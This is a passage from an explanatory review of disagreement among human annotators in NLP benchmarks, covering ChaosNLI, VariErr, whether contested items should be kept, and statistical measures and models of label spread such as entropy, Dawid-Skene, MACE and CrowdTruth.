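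Because of this distinction, a good model could give one probability for the Sir James example but should recognise two readings of the Charlotte pair. The distinction remains a hypothesis about what people were thinking, and it cannot be tested with the ChaosNLI labels. Jiang and de Marneffe suggest collecting sliding-scale answers, several labels per person or written explanations.

### Detecting ambiguity first

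Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, want systems to look for ambiguity before they choose a label. Their example pairs "John likes Mary" with "John doesn't know Mary." Most people would see a contradiction, but Mary might be a celebrity John admires from afar, which would make the pair neutral. Their proposed system would flag the pair, classify the type of ambiguity, write out a version for each reading and label each version.

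They focus on the text because ambiguity there does not depend on the raters or their instructions. In their view, clearer instructions can fix most disagreement about who, what or when a sentence refers to, so it does not reflect a real difference in interpretation. They treat raters' behaviour as a mixture of real variation and error.

The proposal is reasonable, but its categories are less clear than they look. Jayaweera and Dorr use "ambiguity" for everything in Jiang and de Marneffe's "uncertain meaning" class, including vague words, probable inferences and typos. They exclude the pair about Nur Jahan's father and husband because they see the problem as a fault in the instructions. Yet the pair fits Guerdan and colleagues' definition of ambiguity, which covers any instructions that allow more than one interpretation. Jayaweera and Dorr also acknowledge that there is no established method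 for separating ambiguity from the other sources of disagreement, and that datasets with ambiguity labels are lacking.

Xu and Jurgens divide the causes of disagreement into data, task and annotator factors, a scheme meant for any kind of labelling. Data factors include ambiguity and missing context. Task factors include the wording of the instructions, the interface, the order of items, fatigue and the answer scale. Finer scales produce more disagreement than yes/no labels. Annotator factors include errors, personal traits and group membership.

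Xu and Jurgens stress that these factors interact. "Cheesehead" has two uses, but raters disagree about it only if some know one use and some know the other. Either adding context or recruiting all the raters from Wisconsin would end the disagreement. So we can't always identify a single cause from the change that resolves a disagreement.

### Asking raters to check their own reasons

VariErr, the dataset by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, takes up the idea of written explanations and adds a second round:

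1. Four raters labelled 500 ChaosNLI pairs. They could choose several labels for a pair, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each.
2. At least a month later, the same raters saw all the explanations without names, including their own. They judged whether each one made sense for its label.
3. A label counted as an error if none of the people who had explained it approved their own explanation.

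The first round produced 1,933 explanations and the second 7,732 judgements. Raters stood by 89% of their own explanations. Counting each distinct label once per pair, the 500 pairs had 878 labels, of which 129 (15%) were errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report self-identified errors on 188 pairs (37.6%). Since this exceeds the number of erroneous labels, it must include pairs where a rater rejected their own explanation but the label survived because another rater stood by theirs.

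Removing the explanations that their own writers rejected raised alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, from 0.35 to 0.50. Using the judgements of the other three raters instead raised it to 0.69. Some increase is expected because unusual labels are the most likely to attract objections. The remaining variation is more informative. After raters checked their own work, the average number of labels per pair fell only from 1.76 to 1.50.

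Unpopular labels were often not errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the 878 labels by how few of the 100 ChaosNLI raters had chosen them, and only 35 of the 100 least popular were errors. Ranking by the other raters' judgements of the explanations put 47 errors in the top 100. GPT-4, which also saw the explanations, found 46. Deleting rare labels as mistakes would therefore remove many that someone still defends after reconsidering.

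The main definition of error depends heavily on how raters judge their own labels. In one sentence pair, newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents according to the first sentence, and can cost as much as $5 according to the second. A rater chose contradiction because the first sentence "says 5 or 6 cents, not $5", but later withdrew the label, presumably because a low minimum does not rule out a high maximum. The label is therefore an error under the main definition, but it would count as valid by a vote of the other raters, since two of the three accepted the explanation.

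Chew and colleagues reanalysed VariErr and found that the four raters differed widely in how often they rejected their own explanations, while the pair being labelled made almost no difference to the rejection rate. Some of what VariErr counts as error may therefore reflect how strict a rater is. They also found that labels on ambiguous pairs had nine times the odds of departing from the consensus, but about a third lower odds of being rejected by their own writers. This fits the idea that people disagree about ambiguous items for reasons they still accept later. However, they identified the ambiguous pairs from the labels themselves, so the finding about consensus is partly circular. Four raters are also too few to say much about people in general.

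Raters can choose the same label for different reasons. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, sorted the VariErr explanations by type of reasoning. Even when all four raters chose the same label, about a quarter of the comparisons between two raters' explanations showed different types of reasoning. Raters also sometimes chose different labels for the same reason. In one item, the first sentence describes an author's hunches about agency management and the second says that they weren't realistic. Two raters from another dataset both relied on the fact that the first sentence doesn't say whether the hunches were realistic, but one chose neutral and the other contradiction. They seem to have read the sentences the same way but disagreed about what the labels mean.

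In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) tested whether language models could replace the raters in both rounds. Three of the four models explained all three labels on every pair, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence that a label is valid. Zuo and colleagues also trained two small models on VariErr with and without the labels that raters had identified as errors. Removing those labels made the models' predictions less like the ChaosNLI label distributions, and KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference, rose from about 0.17 to 0.25. This does not show that the removed labels were valid, because the training gave equal weight to every label that remained on a pair, and the ChaosNLI distributions probably contain errors of their own.

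*Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) sets aside the question of error and uses VariErr to model how each rater explains their labels.

### Readings that are possible but careless

Some answers are hard to call either errors or valid variation. In a sentence pair about empty hospital beds, the second sentence adds "said the report", although the first mentions no report, so the strictly correct answer is neutral. But 97 of 100 people, all of whom had passed several rounds of screening and training, chose entailment. They probably treated the source as a minor detail. When another pair added that windsurfing equipment was available "all year round", only 7 people overlooked the addition.

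In the similar pair about the townsfolk, 68 of 100 people chose entailment, although something can sound convincing when the townsfolk say it without their being convinced themselves. Jayaweera and Dorr regard overlooking a small addition as natural variation, and being swayed by shared wording as more likely an error. The difference is not obvious, since in both cases most people missed a detail that a careful reader would notice.

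A second look would not necessarily settle such cases. Someone who rereads the hospital pair might correct the label, or might reasonably reply that nobody would object to "said the report" in ordinary conversation. Whether the answer is an error depends on the standard of reading the benchmark is supposed to test, which the builder has to set in the instructions. A benchmark that checks whether summaries invent sources should count the 97 people as wrong, but a benchmark of everyday understanding should not.

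## The case for keeping contested items and the evidence for it

The argument for keeping contested items rests on three claims:

1. The spread recurs when new people answer the same items.
2. Giving raters more context does not remove it.
3. The benchmark's purpose is to measure something that depends on human judgement, such as what a reader would conclude from a sentence.

If disagreement on contested items recurs, context does not remove it, and the benchmark is meant to measure human judgement, then removing those items changes what the benchmark measures, because the score covers only the cases on which people agree. Researchers have tested the first two conditions, mostly on natural language inference. Whether the third holds depends on the benchmark.

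### Origins of the argument

The slogan for this argument, that disagreement "is not noise but signal", comes from Aroyo and Welty's *Truth Is a Lie* (2015). They asked online workers which relation a sentence expressed between two medical terms. Everyone chose "treats" for a sentence that calls antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. Workers split between "treats" and "prevents" for a sentence saying that DDT was used to control the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were scarce in the Second World War. The second sentence only implies that antibiotics work against typhus, which the split vote shows and a single label would hide.

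Aroyo and Welty also object to using longer instructions to end disagreement. In their experience, detailed guidelines made raters agree without improving the labels. One set of guidelines from 2002 told raters to treat geographic relations as fixed. Under that rule, a sentence about Monica Lewinsky coming somewhere to escape the chaos in the US capital counted as placing her in the capital. Raters who follow the rule will agree on a label that contradicts a natural reading of the sentence.

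They did not treat every answer as informative, though. They compared each worker with the others, and classed workers as low quality if they consistently disagreed with the group and did not generally agree with any other worker.

In *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021) extended the argument to benchmarks. Researchers had begun to train models on raters' disagreements, but mostly still scored those models against a single answer key. Basile and colleagues say that removing contested items discards information and is unnecessary because ways to score models on such items already exist. They accept that keeping the items may lower scores, but think the lower scores reflect models' performance more accurately.

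Basile and colleagues were partly answering *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021). Bowman and Dahl want test items to have "reliably correct" labels, and they count legitimate disagreement as a threat to this, along with careless labels and unclear instructions. Their example is whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". Most speakers of US English would say no, but some officials have argued for yes. Bowman and Dahl ask benchmark builders to remove erroneous items but to "properly handle" ambiguous ones, which need not mean deleting them, so the two positions are closer than Basile and colleagues suggest.

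The view that disagreement is informative has since become common. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on data labelling from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025, and they call it a fallacy to treat disagreement as noise.

### Fifty ratings for each sentence pair

*Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019) reports the best-known test of whether the spread in annotators' judgments is noise. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took 100 sentence pairs from each of five inference datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI. Fifty online workers used a slider to rate whether the second sentence in each pair was true given the first, from definitely false at one end to definitely true at the other. The middle meant that it could be either. They then removed 14 workers whose ratings correlated poorly with other people's and 37 who had given too few usable ratings. This left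 496 pairs, with an average of 39 ratings each.

If a pair has one true answer and raters differ only through noise, their ratings should form a single peak around that answer, which may be narrow for an easy pair and wide for a hard one. If groups of raters favour different answers, the ratings should form several peaks. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set ten ratings aside and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single bell-shaped peak and one with as many peaks as needed. They then checked which model gave the ten held-out ratings a higher probability. The test needs held-out ratings because extra peaks can always be made to fit the ratings used for fitting, but they improve predictions of other ratings only if the peaks are real.

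For most pairs, a model with one peak was enough. Where the model with several peaks gave a different result, it nearly always predicted the unseen ratings better. About 20% of the pairs had a second peak that accounted for more than a fifth of the ratings, and very few had a third peak. In one such pair, raters disagreed about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful, and in another, about whether someone who confesses that something happened must be telling the truth.

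Bowman and Dahl cite this result as showing that 20% of examples are "significantly ambiguous", which goes a little too far. A second peak shows that a sizeable group of raters gave a different answer, but doesn't show why. Those raters could have read the sentence differently, drawn a vague boundary in a different place, or made the same mistake.

### Whether the slider creates false peaks

The peaks could also come from how people use the slider. Even if everyone thinks a sentence is probably true, some raters may move the slider to the far end for anything probable, while others stop two-thirds of the way along. The ratings would then have two peaks, although nobody disagrees about the sentence.

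Gantt, Kane and White (2020), in *Natural Language Inference with Mixed Effects*, plotted how individual raters in Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's data used the slider on the same 20 pairs, and found that the patterns varied widely. They then trained language models to predict individual raters' answers in two other inference datasets. The predictions improved when the model could learn each rater's general habits, such as a tendency to give high ratings, but did not improve further when it could also learn a separate way of interpreting the sentences for each rater. Gantt and colleagues conclude that the differences between raters are probably shallow.

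Pavlick and Kwiatkowski anticipated part of the problem and rescaled the ratings so that each rater had the same average and spread within a batch of 20 pairs. This corrects for raters who rate everything high or use only a small part of the slider. It does not fully correct for raters who jump to the far end, because rescaling cannot change the pattern of their answers.

The results from the other two datasets are also less damaging than they first appear, because those datasets contain sentences such as "Someone thought that something happened", which leave little room for different interpretations. But even in the one where raters chose from three labels instead of using a slider, their habits differed, especially in how readily they chose neutral. Replacing the slider with labels therefore does not entirely remove the problem. The 20% figure is best treated as a rough estimate, and stronger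 evidence has to come from studies that did not use a slider.

### Whether more context removes the disagreement

Raters may also disagree because isolated sentences leave out details that each person fills in differently. To test this, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took sentences from Wikipedia and replaced one word in each with a related word, such as its opposite or a more general term. Raters judged whether the original implied the altered version. Depending on the condition, they saw just the two words, the two full sentences, or the altered sentence and the paragraph containing the original.

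| What raters saw | Variance of the ratings | Advantage of the several-peak model |
|---|---|---|
| Two words | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Two sentences | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| A paragraph and a sentence | 0.56 | 0.22 |

The last column shows how much better the several-peak model predicted unseen ratings. Both measures of disagreement were higher with a paragraph than with two words. In one example, raters mostly agreed that "boating" might or might not involve "picnicking". Given a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, raters split into a larger group that leaned towards contradiction and a smaller one that stayed near neutral.

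Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call the experiment exploratory. Longer texts tire raters, and tired raters give more scattered answers. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski argue that random inattention would raise the variance but would not create separate peaks, so the last column is more informative. It hardly changes between sentences and paragraphs. The safest conclusion is only that the extra text did not reduce disagreement.

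In a newer test by Riedler and colleagues, the same five people judged 225 sentences twice, first against a caption and later against the photo that the caption described. Photos show many details that captions omit, but they did not make the raters agree more often. Disagreement fell on 63 items and rose on 85, and the average rose slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. The photos clearly changed people's answers, since on another 27 items the raters were unanimous both times but switched together to a different label. Raters were about as confident with a photo as with a caption, including on the items that divided them.

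Other studies have found that context or instructions can help. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) cites one in which detailed instructions increased agreement among people assessing machine translation, and another in which people rating hate speech changed their judgements after learning the author's probable race or dialect. *Why They Link* (2026) describes two tweets that five workers labelled again after seeing the surrounding conversation. Four of the five then agreed about one tweet, but the group still split 3–2 on the other.

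These findings are compatible because context helps only if it answers the question that divides raters. Knowing who called William a "Cheesehead" could settle whether the word was an insult, but a paragraph about a canal gives raters no information about picnics. The claim that more context does not remove disagreement is therefore well supported for general background, but not for a specific missing fact. If a builder can identify such a fact, adding it to the item is better than deleting the item or treating the split as a difference in judgement.

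### A hundred labels for each item

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) introduced ChaosNLI in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. They collected 100 labels for each of 4,645 items, asking annotators to choose a label instead of using a slider. About two-thirds of the items are sentence pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI, with the usual three labels. The rest come from abductive inference, a task in which people read the beginning and end of a short story and choose which of two events better explains what happened in between.

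Some items divided people almost evenly. In one SNLI pair, the first sentence describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute. The second says "The person is falling to safety with the parachute." Fifty people chose entailment and 50 chose neutral. The original five votes had been 3–2 for entailment, so the answer key marks neutral as wrong.

Other items turned out not to be contested. For one pair, raters judged whether a woman on a bench wearing headphones is listening to music. The original vote was 3–2 for entailment, but 93 of the 100 new raters chose neutral, so five votes had been too few to show what most people would answer.

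Nie and colleagues gave 200 items from each part to 100 people who had not been on the first panel, to estimate human performance for comparison with language models.

| | SNLI | MultiNLI | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items with 100 labels | 1,514 | 1,599 | 1,532 |
| Majority label differs from the original key | 25% | 32% | 11% |
| The same changes as a share of the full set | 3.8% | 5.1% | 11% |
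| Second panel's majority matches the first panel's | 94% | 86% | 97% |
| Second panel's majority matches the original key | 78% | 66% | 89% |

The two panels also produced very similar label distributions. On a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means completely different, the average distance between them was 0.06 for SNLI, 0.07 for MultiNLI and 0.04 for the stories. Two random samples of 100 answers from a single population would differ by about that much by chance. This is the best evidence that the spread recurs with new raters. But both panels were online workers with the same instructions, so the similarity does not show that other kinds of people would answer the same way.

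The high rates of change do not apply to the full datasets, because Nie and colleagues chose SNLI and MultiNLI pairs with low agreement. They took only pairs whose original label had three of five votes, from development sets of about 10,000 pairs each. The changed labels make up 3.8% of the full SNLI set and 5.1% of the full MultiNLI set. These are minimum figures, since relabeling the remaining pairs might have changed more labels.

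The selection can affect other findings too. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, found that ChaosNLI raters disagreed somewhat more when the second sentence contained a word such as "not", "only" or "most", though such features explained only a few percent of the variation between items. Choi (2026), in *Selection Shapes the Boundary*, then looked for the same pattern in the full SNLI and MultiNLI development sets and did not find it. Sentences with these words had, if anything, slightly higher agreement, but the difference was too small to matter by a standard Choi had set in advance. Part of the original finding may have come from errors in the software that identified the words. Even so, a pattern in ChaosNLI may not hold for ordinary inference items.

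### Whether careless workers explain the spread

Online workers earn little per item and have a reason to hurry, so some of the spread could be carelessness. Nie and colleagues required applicants for the inference items to label five easy pairs correctly to guard against this, and 40% failed. Those who passed did a short training round, and about one in ten of their later items was a hidden check with a known answer. Workers who scored below 75% on the checks, or missed four in a row, could not continue. The remaining workers got about 92% of the checks right.

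This makes random clicking an unlikely explanation for a 50–50 split, and recurrence shows that the spread does not depend on who happened to answer. But recurrence does not show that every answer is defensible, because many attentive people can make the same mistake. If a fifth of readers overlook the same word, about a fifth of the next panel will too, and the two distributions will match.

The VariErr data from Weber-Genzel and colleagues help test this objection, because all 500 pairs come from ChaosNLI. When raters checked their own explanations, the number of labels beyond one per pair fell by about a third. When the other three raters judged those explanations instead, it fell by nearly two-thirds. The objection is partly right, but a substantial share of the disagreement remains after either check.

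In the same judgements, Chew and colleagues found that some raters consistently accepted certain fellow raters' explanations more readily than others', even after allowing for each rater's strictness and how hard each pair was to judge. This pattern could come from a shared way of reading, but not from random slips. They regard it as evidence for human label variation but not proof, since two people may also share a bad habit. The analysis also includes raters' judgements of their own explanations, which could account for part of the pattern.

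Using experts would not necessarily remove the spread either. In Aroyo and Welty's medical task, experts agreed with each other on only 30% of the sentences. They also made a mistake that the online workers avoided. One sentence says only that a physician identified the relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease, but experts labelled it as saying that one causes the other because they knew this to be true.

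### Why falling accuracy supports both sides

Nie and colleagues also grouped the ChaosNLI items by how much people agreed on them and tested several language models of the time on each group. Accuracy against the majority label fell from about 0.9 on the items with the most agreement to about 0.5 on those with the least, where most models scored below 0.6 and some did no better than a simple baseline.

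This result can support removing contested items. If 55 of 100 people choose entailment for an item and 45 choose neutral, the key is entailment, but a person picked at random would match it only 55% of the time. A model that scores 55% on such items may be as good at the task as a typical reader, and one that scores 60% may just be luckier. Nie and colleagues themselves question whether comparing models by accuracy on these items is useful.

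Bowman and Dahl describe a related problem, which is that a model can appear far better than humans at understanding language when it is only better at guessing what most people say. If 60% of people answer yes to each item and 40% answer no, people who give their own opinions will match the majority label 60% of the time on average. A model that has learned to predict the popular answer could score 100%.

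The result can also support keeping contested items. The models had nearly solved the items on which people agreed, so most of their remaining errors were on contested ones. Removing those would leave the benchmark with little to measure and no information about how models respond when readers differ. Nie and colleagues propose keeping them and comparing a model's probabilities with the full distribution of human labels. The models they tested matched that distribution poorly.

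Both sides can therefore agree that accuracy against a single label means little on a contested item. They disagree about whether to remove the item or change how it is scored. Removal is defensible if a builder has only five labels per item and must report accuracy, but the case for it is much weaker when there are enough labels to estimate their distribution.

### When the answer depends on human judgement

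Mathematics is the clearest exception to the argument for keeping the spread of answers. Suppose 40 of 100 people get a sum wrong because they forget to carry a digit. The same spread may recur among the next 100 people, and a paragraph of background will not remove it, but the answers that miss the carried digit are still wrong. Aroyo and Welty accept this limit and restrict their theory to matters "outside mathematics".

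Even with that restriction, the theory is too broad, because under it truth elsewhere is entirely relative. Online workers' opinions don't affect whether antibiotics cure typhus, but how people read a particular sentence about antibiotics and typhus does affect what it conveys. That narrower claim about meaning is enough to support the argument for keeping contested items.

A mathematics problem that people get wrong is still a good test if the question is clear and the answer key is correct, so the benchmark builder can keep it with its single answer. The raters' mistakes may help show how hard the problem is, but a model should not get credit for reproducing them.

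Natural language inference is less clear-cut, because researchers have defined it in two ways. In formal logic, one sentence implies another only if the second is true in every possible situation where the first is true. Under that definition, many raters' answers are wrong, however common they are. Most datasets instead define inference as what a person reading the first sentence would typically conclude. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski use this definition, and they kept their instructions short so that raters would judge naturally. They argue that if the aim is to model the conclusions people draw, and people draw different ones, those differences are part of what should be modeled.

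Removal can affect many items in benchmarks of this second kind. Choi's counts imply that requiring four matching votes out of five would delete about one pair in six from the SNLI and MultiNLI development sets. Some features of the data would stay about the same. About a third of all MultiNLI pairs contain a word such as "not", "only" or "most" in the second sentence, compared with 35% of pairs with a unanimous vote. But the benchmarks would lose many of the cases in which a reader has to decide how loosely a sentence can be read, as with the parachute.

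A filter based on five votes would also remove some pairs that most people agree on, such as the one about the woman with the headphones, which 93 of 100 people labeled the same way. It would keep other pairs that divide a larger group. In a pilot study, Nie and colleagues collected 50 labels for each of 100 SNLI pairs on which the original five raters had been unanimous, and found some disagreement. The entropy of the labels, which measures their spread, averaged 0.31 on these pairs, compared with 0.80 on the SNLI pairs in ChaosNLI.

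## Measuring the spread of human answers to one item

Entropy is one of several measures of how much raters' answers to an item differ. The right measure depends partly on whether the answers are unordered labels, such as entailment and neutral, or points on a scale.

### Majority share, entropy and pairwise agreement

The simplest measure for unordered labels is the majority share, the proportion of raters who chose the most common answer. It ignores how the other raters voted. Entropy uses the whole label distribution. If p is the share of raters who chose a given answer, then

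entropy = −(sum of p × ln p over all the answers)

Entropy is 0 when all raters agree and highest when they divide evenly, at 0.69 for two answers and 1.10 for three. Pairwise agreement is the share of rater pairs in which both raters gave the item the same label.

Three ChaosNLI pairs, each with 100 labels, show how the measures differ. Two are the pairs about the headphones and the parachute. The third comes from *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023). The first sentence of this third pair describes a Roman temple to Jupiter and a church that later stood on the same site, and the second says that the church had a temple to Jupiter.

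| Pair | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Majority share | Entropy | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headphones | 7 | 93 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| Parachute | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Temple | 25 | 25 | 50 | 0.50 | 1.04 | 0.37 |

The parachute and temple pairs have the same majority share, but the other two measures show that raters were more divided about the temple.

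Entropy values from different papers may not be comparable, because the logarithm base can differ and papers don't always give it. Nie and colleagues, for example, write only "log" in their formula. The values here use natural logarithms, and base-2 logarithms would make them 1.44 times as large.

### Range, variance and two peaks

When raters score an item on a scale, the distance between their answers also matters. The range is the highest score minus the lowest. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

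variance = sum of (score − mean)² / number of raters

Suppose ten raters score two comments from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very offensive):

| | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Mean | Range | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment A | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Comment B | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The two comments have the same mean and variance, but most raters put comment A in the middle, while comment B splits them into two groups with nobody in between. The range is misleading here because it is larger for comment A and depends on only two raters. Entropy is also higher for comment A (1.23 against 0.69), since it ignores the order of the scores. Variance alone is enough to identify an even split between 1 and 5, which has the highest possible variance on this scale (4), but not a milder split.

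The bimodality coefficient is a quick check for two peaks:

bimodality coefficient = (skewness² + 1) / kurtosis

Skewness measures how lopsided the scores are, and kurtosis measures how much of the variance comes from scores far from the mean. The bimodality coefficient is 0.29 for comment A and 1, its maximum, for comment B. Scores spread evenly along a continuous scale would get 0.56, so people often read higher values as a sign of two peaks. However, any item gets a 1 if its raters used only two scores, even if nine raters chose 4 and one chose 5. The coefficient is therefore useful only alongside the variance. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's test on unseen ratings is stricter but needs dozens of ratings per item.

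Variance also treats every step on the scale as equally large. The Stanford AIMS Lab points out that the gap between "poor" and "fair" need not equal the gap between "good" and "excellent". It describes a model with thresholds for moving from one score to the next. A rater who is reluctant to give a 5 has a high threshold for that score, which the model can separate from the rater's opinion of the item.

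Since each measure hides something, builders should publish the number of raters who gave each answer. Anyone can then calculate the measure they need.

### How little five raters reveal

A builder usually wants to know how a larger population would answer, and five raters provide little information about that. Suppose an item has two possible answers, and the builder keeps it only if at least four of five randomly chosen raters agree:

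| Split in the population | Chance of keeping the item | Chance of keeping it with the minority's answer as the key |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 37.5% | – |
| 60–40 | 42.4% | 8.7% |
| 70–30 | 55.9% | 3.1% |
| 80–20 | 74.4% | 0.7% |
| 90–10 | 91.9% | below 0.1% |

The filter keeps more than a third of the items that split the population evenly, and removes 8.1% of the items on which nine in ten people agree. Of the items it keeps that split the population 60–40, about one in five has the less popular answer marked as correct.

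Five votes also leave great uncertainty about any single item. The intervals here assume a uniform prior, meaning that every possible population share is equally likely before the vote. After a 3–2 vote, the 95% interval for the true share of people who favour the winning answer is about 0.22 to 0.88, and there is a 34% chance that most people favour the other answer. Even after a 5–0 vote, the interval runs from 0.54 to almost 1. With 100 raters split 60–40, it is about 0.50 to 0.69.

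Chance can therefore produce a majority like the original 3–2 vote for entailment on the headphones pair. If 7% of people favour entailment, at least three of five raters will choose it about 3 times in 1,000. That is rare, but SNLI's development set has about 10,000 pairs, so it could still contain some votes like this.

### Why entropy from few raters is too low

Small samples also make entropy too low on average. If the population is evenly split between two answers, the true entropy is 0.69. Five raters can only vote 3–2, 4–1 or 5–0, which give entropies of 0.67, 0.50 and 0. The average, weighted by how often each split occurs, is 0.58.

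Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, describe a simple correction, named after Miller and Madow:

corrected entropy = calculated entropy + (number of categories − 1) / (2 × number of raters)

With two answer categories and five raters, the correction adds 0.10, close to the actual shortfall of 0.12. With 100 raters it adds only 0.005. Items with the same number of categories and raters all get the same correction, so it does not change their ranking by disagreement. The correction matters when the number of raters varies, because without it an item with five labels will tend to look less contested than an equally divisive item with 100.

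Arora and colleagues show how this bias can distort a result. They repeated a study of the link between nouns' grammatical gender and the adjectives used with them. The study compares entropies calculated from different amounts of data. When they used a better estimate of entropy, the measured link for Italian fell from 20.0% of its possible maximum to 11.4%. The study involved large vocabularies, where the bias is much worse than with three labels.

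Pairwise agreement doesn't have this bias. For an evenly divided population, it averages 0.50 whether there are five raters or 100, although with five its value for a single item is still very uncertain.

### Dawid and Skene's model

Some of the spread may come from raters who are careless or do not understand the task. Researchers can use statistical models to look for these raters in the pattern of answers across many items. The best-known model is from Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). According to *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023), Dawid and Skene applied it to anaesthetists' ratings, on a four-point scale, of 45 patients' health before surgery.

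The model assumes that every item has one true answer, which nobody observes directly. It gives each rater an error table, which lists how likely that rater is to choose each label for each true answer. The calculation has four steps:

1. Use the share of votes for each answer as a first guess at how likely it is to be true.
2. From these guesses, estimate how common each true answer is and fill in each rater's error table.
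3. Use the error tables to recalculate the probability of each true answer for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter work through the third step for an item with two possible answers. Raters A and B chose answer 1, and rater C chose answer 2.

| | If answer 1 is true | If answer 2 is true |
|---|---|---|
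| How common the answer is | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Chance that rater A chooses 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Chance that rater B chooses 1 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Chance that rater C chooses 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Product of the four numbers | 0.00975 | 0.0768 |
| Probability after rescaling to a total of 1 | 0.11 | 0.89 |

Answer 1 won the vote, but its probability of being correct is only 0.11 because it is the rarer answer, raters A and B often choose it by mistake, and rater C seldom misses it when it is correct. If both answers were equally common, the probability would be 0.34.

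A rater who picks labels without looking at the items has no effect on the model's result. For example, someone who chooses answer 1 for 90% of items is equally likely to choose it whichever answer is true, so their votes give no information about the truth. A rater who is always wrong on a yes/no task is as informative as one who is always right, because the model can reverse the answers. But Passonneau and Carpenter warn that the model cannot recover the true answers if too many raters are like this.

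Error tables are hard to estimate for raters who have labelled only a few items. Pullin and colleagues describe versions that pool information across raters or use simpler tables.

### MACE and the assumption of one true answer

In *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) use a simpler model of carelessness. MACE assumes that a rater who tries always gives the true answer, while one who does not try picks a label by habit, for example by always taking the first option. Each rater has a trust value, the probability that they try on any given item, and MACE estimates these values together with the true answers.

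On 800 sentence pairs labelled by 164 online workers, MACE matched the expert labels 93% of the time, compared with 90% for a majority vote. The trust values from its better version correlated at 0.91 with the workers' actual accuracy, compared with 0.78 for a simpler measure, how often each worker agreed with the others. Hovy and colleagues also let users leave out the items whose MACE labels are least certain. Dropping 10% of the pairs this way raised accuracy from 93% to 95%, but this is another way of filtering out contested items.

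MACE and the Dawid-Skene model both assume that each item has one true answer, so they treat a defensible minority answer as an error. MACE also assumes that a rater who gives such an answer was not trying. Xu and Jurgens likewise criticize such models for attributing disagreement to unreliable raters rather than to ambiguous items. They also mention NUTMEG, a newer model that estimates a separate answer for each group of raters.

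These models can assign a probability close to 1 to one answer when people are divided. Suppose 100 raters are each right 80% of the time on yes/no questions, yes and no are correct equally often, and one item splits 60–40. In Dawid and Skene's model, 40 votes on each side cancel out, and each of the other 20 multiplies the odds in favour of the majority's answer by 0.8/0.2, or 4. The final odds are about a trillion to one, even though 40% of raters chose the other answer, so the model's probability can't be used to measure the spread of human answers.

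Pullin and colleagues acknowledge the limit, saying they aim to estimate the true category "to the extent that this is meaningful and well-defined". Medical diagnoses often meet that condition, but a benchmark builder would need to justify assuming that a comment has a true toxicity category before using the model to estimate it.

### CrowdTruth scores

CrowdTruth does not assume a single true answer. *CrowdTruth 2.0* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) calculates scores between 0 and 1 for each rater, item and label.

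| Score | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Item | Average similarity between two raters' answers to the item |
| Rater | Average similarity to other individual raters, multiplied by average similarity to everyone else's pooled answers |
| Label | Probability that one rater chooses the label for an item if another rater has chosen it |

When each rater picks one label, two answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. The scores also weight one another, so a disagreement with a low-scoring rater does little to lower an item's score, and a disagreement on a low-scoring item does little to lower a rater's score. All scores start at 1, and the software recalculates them until they stop changing significantly.

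In *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers*, if 19 of 20 raters choose one label, the remaining rater takes a heavy penalty, but the penalty is lower when raters divide evenly. This is because the item score in the first round of calculation is 0.90 for a 19–1 vote and 0.47 for a 10–10 vote, so the 19–1 item counts for almost twice as much in the raters' scores.

CrowdTruth also measures how clearly each label applies to an item:

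clarity = sum of the scores of raters who chose the label / sum of the scores of all the item's raters

Suppose six of ten raters call a comment toxic. If two of the six have a rater score of 0.3 and everyone else has 0.9, the clarity of "toxic" is 4.2/7.8, or 0.54, slightly below its unweighted share of 0.60. The result is still a distribution over answers, but careless raters have less influence on it.

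Rater scores still depend on agreement, so a careful rater who often holds a minority view will get a low score. The weighting will then make that view look rarer than it is.

### Control items

Builders can also check raters on separate items with known answers, as Nie and colleagues did for ChaosNLI. This avoids judging people by their answers to the contested items, but the control items need to be uncontested. Nie and colleagues collected 50 labels for each candidate control item and used only the items on which more than 95% of raters agreed.

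Jiang and colleagues had less success when they tried to screen out careless raters with 12 MultiNLI pairs on which the original five raters had been unanimous. Their own raters disagreed even on these pairs and gave legitimate reasons, so the pairs could not be used for screening.

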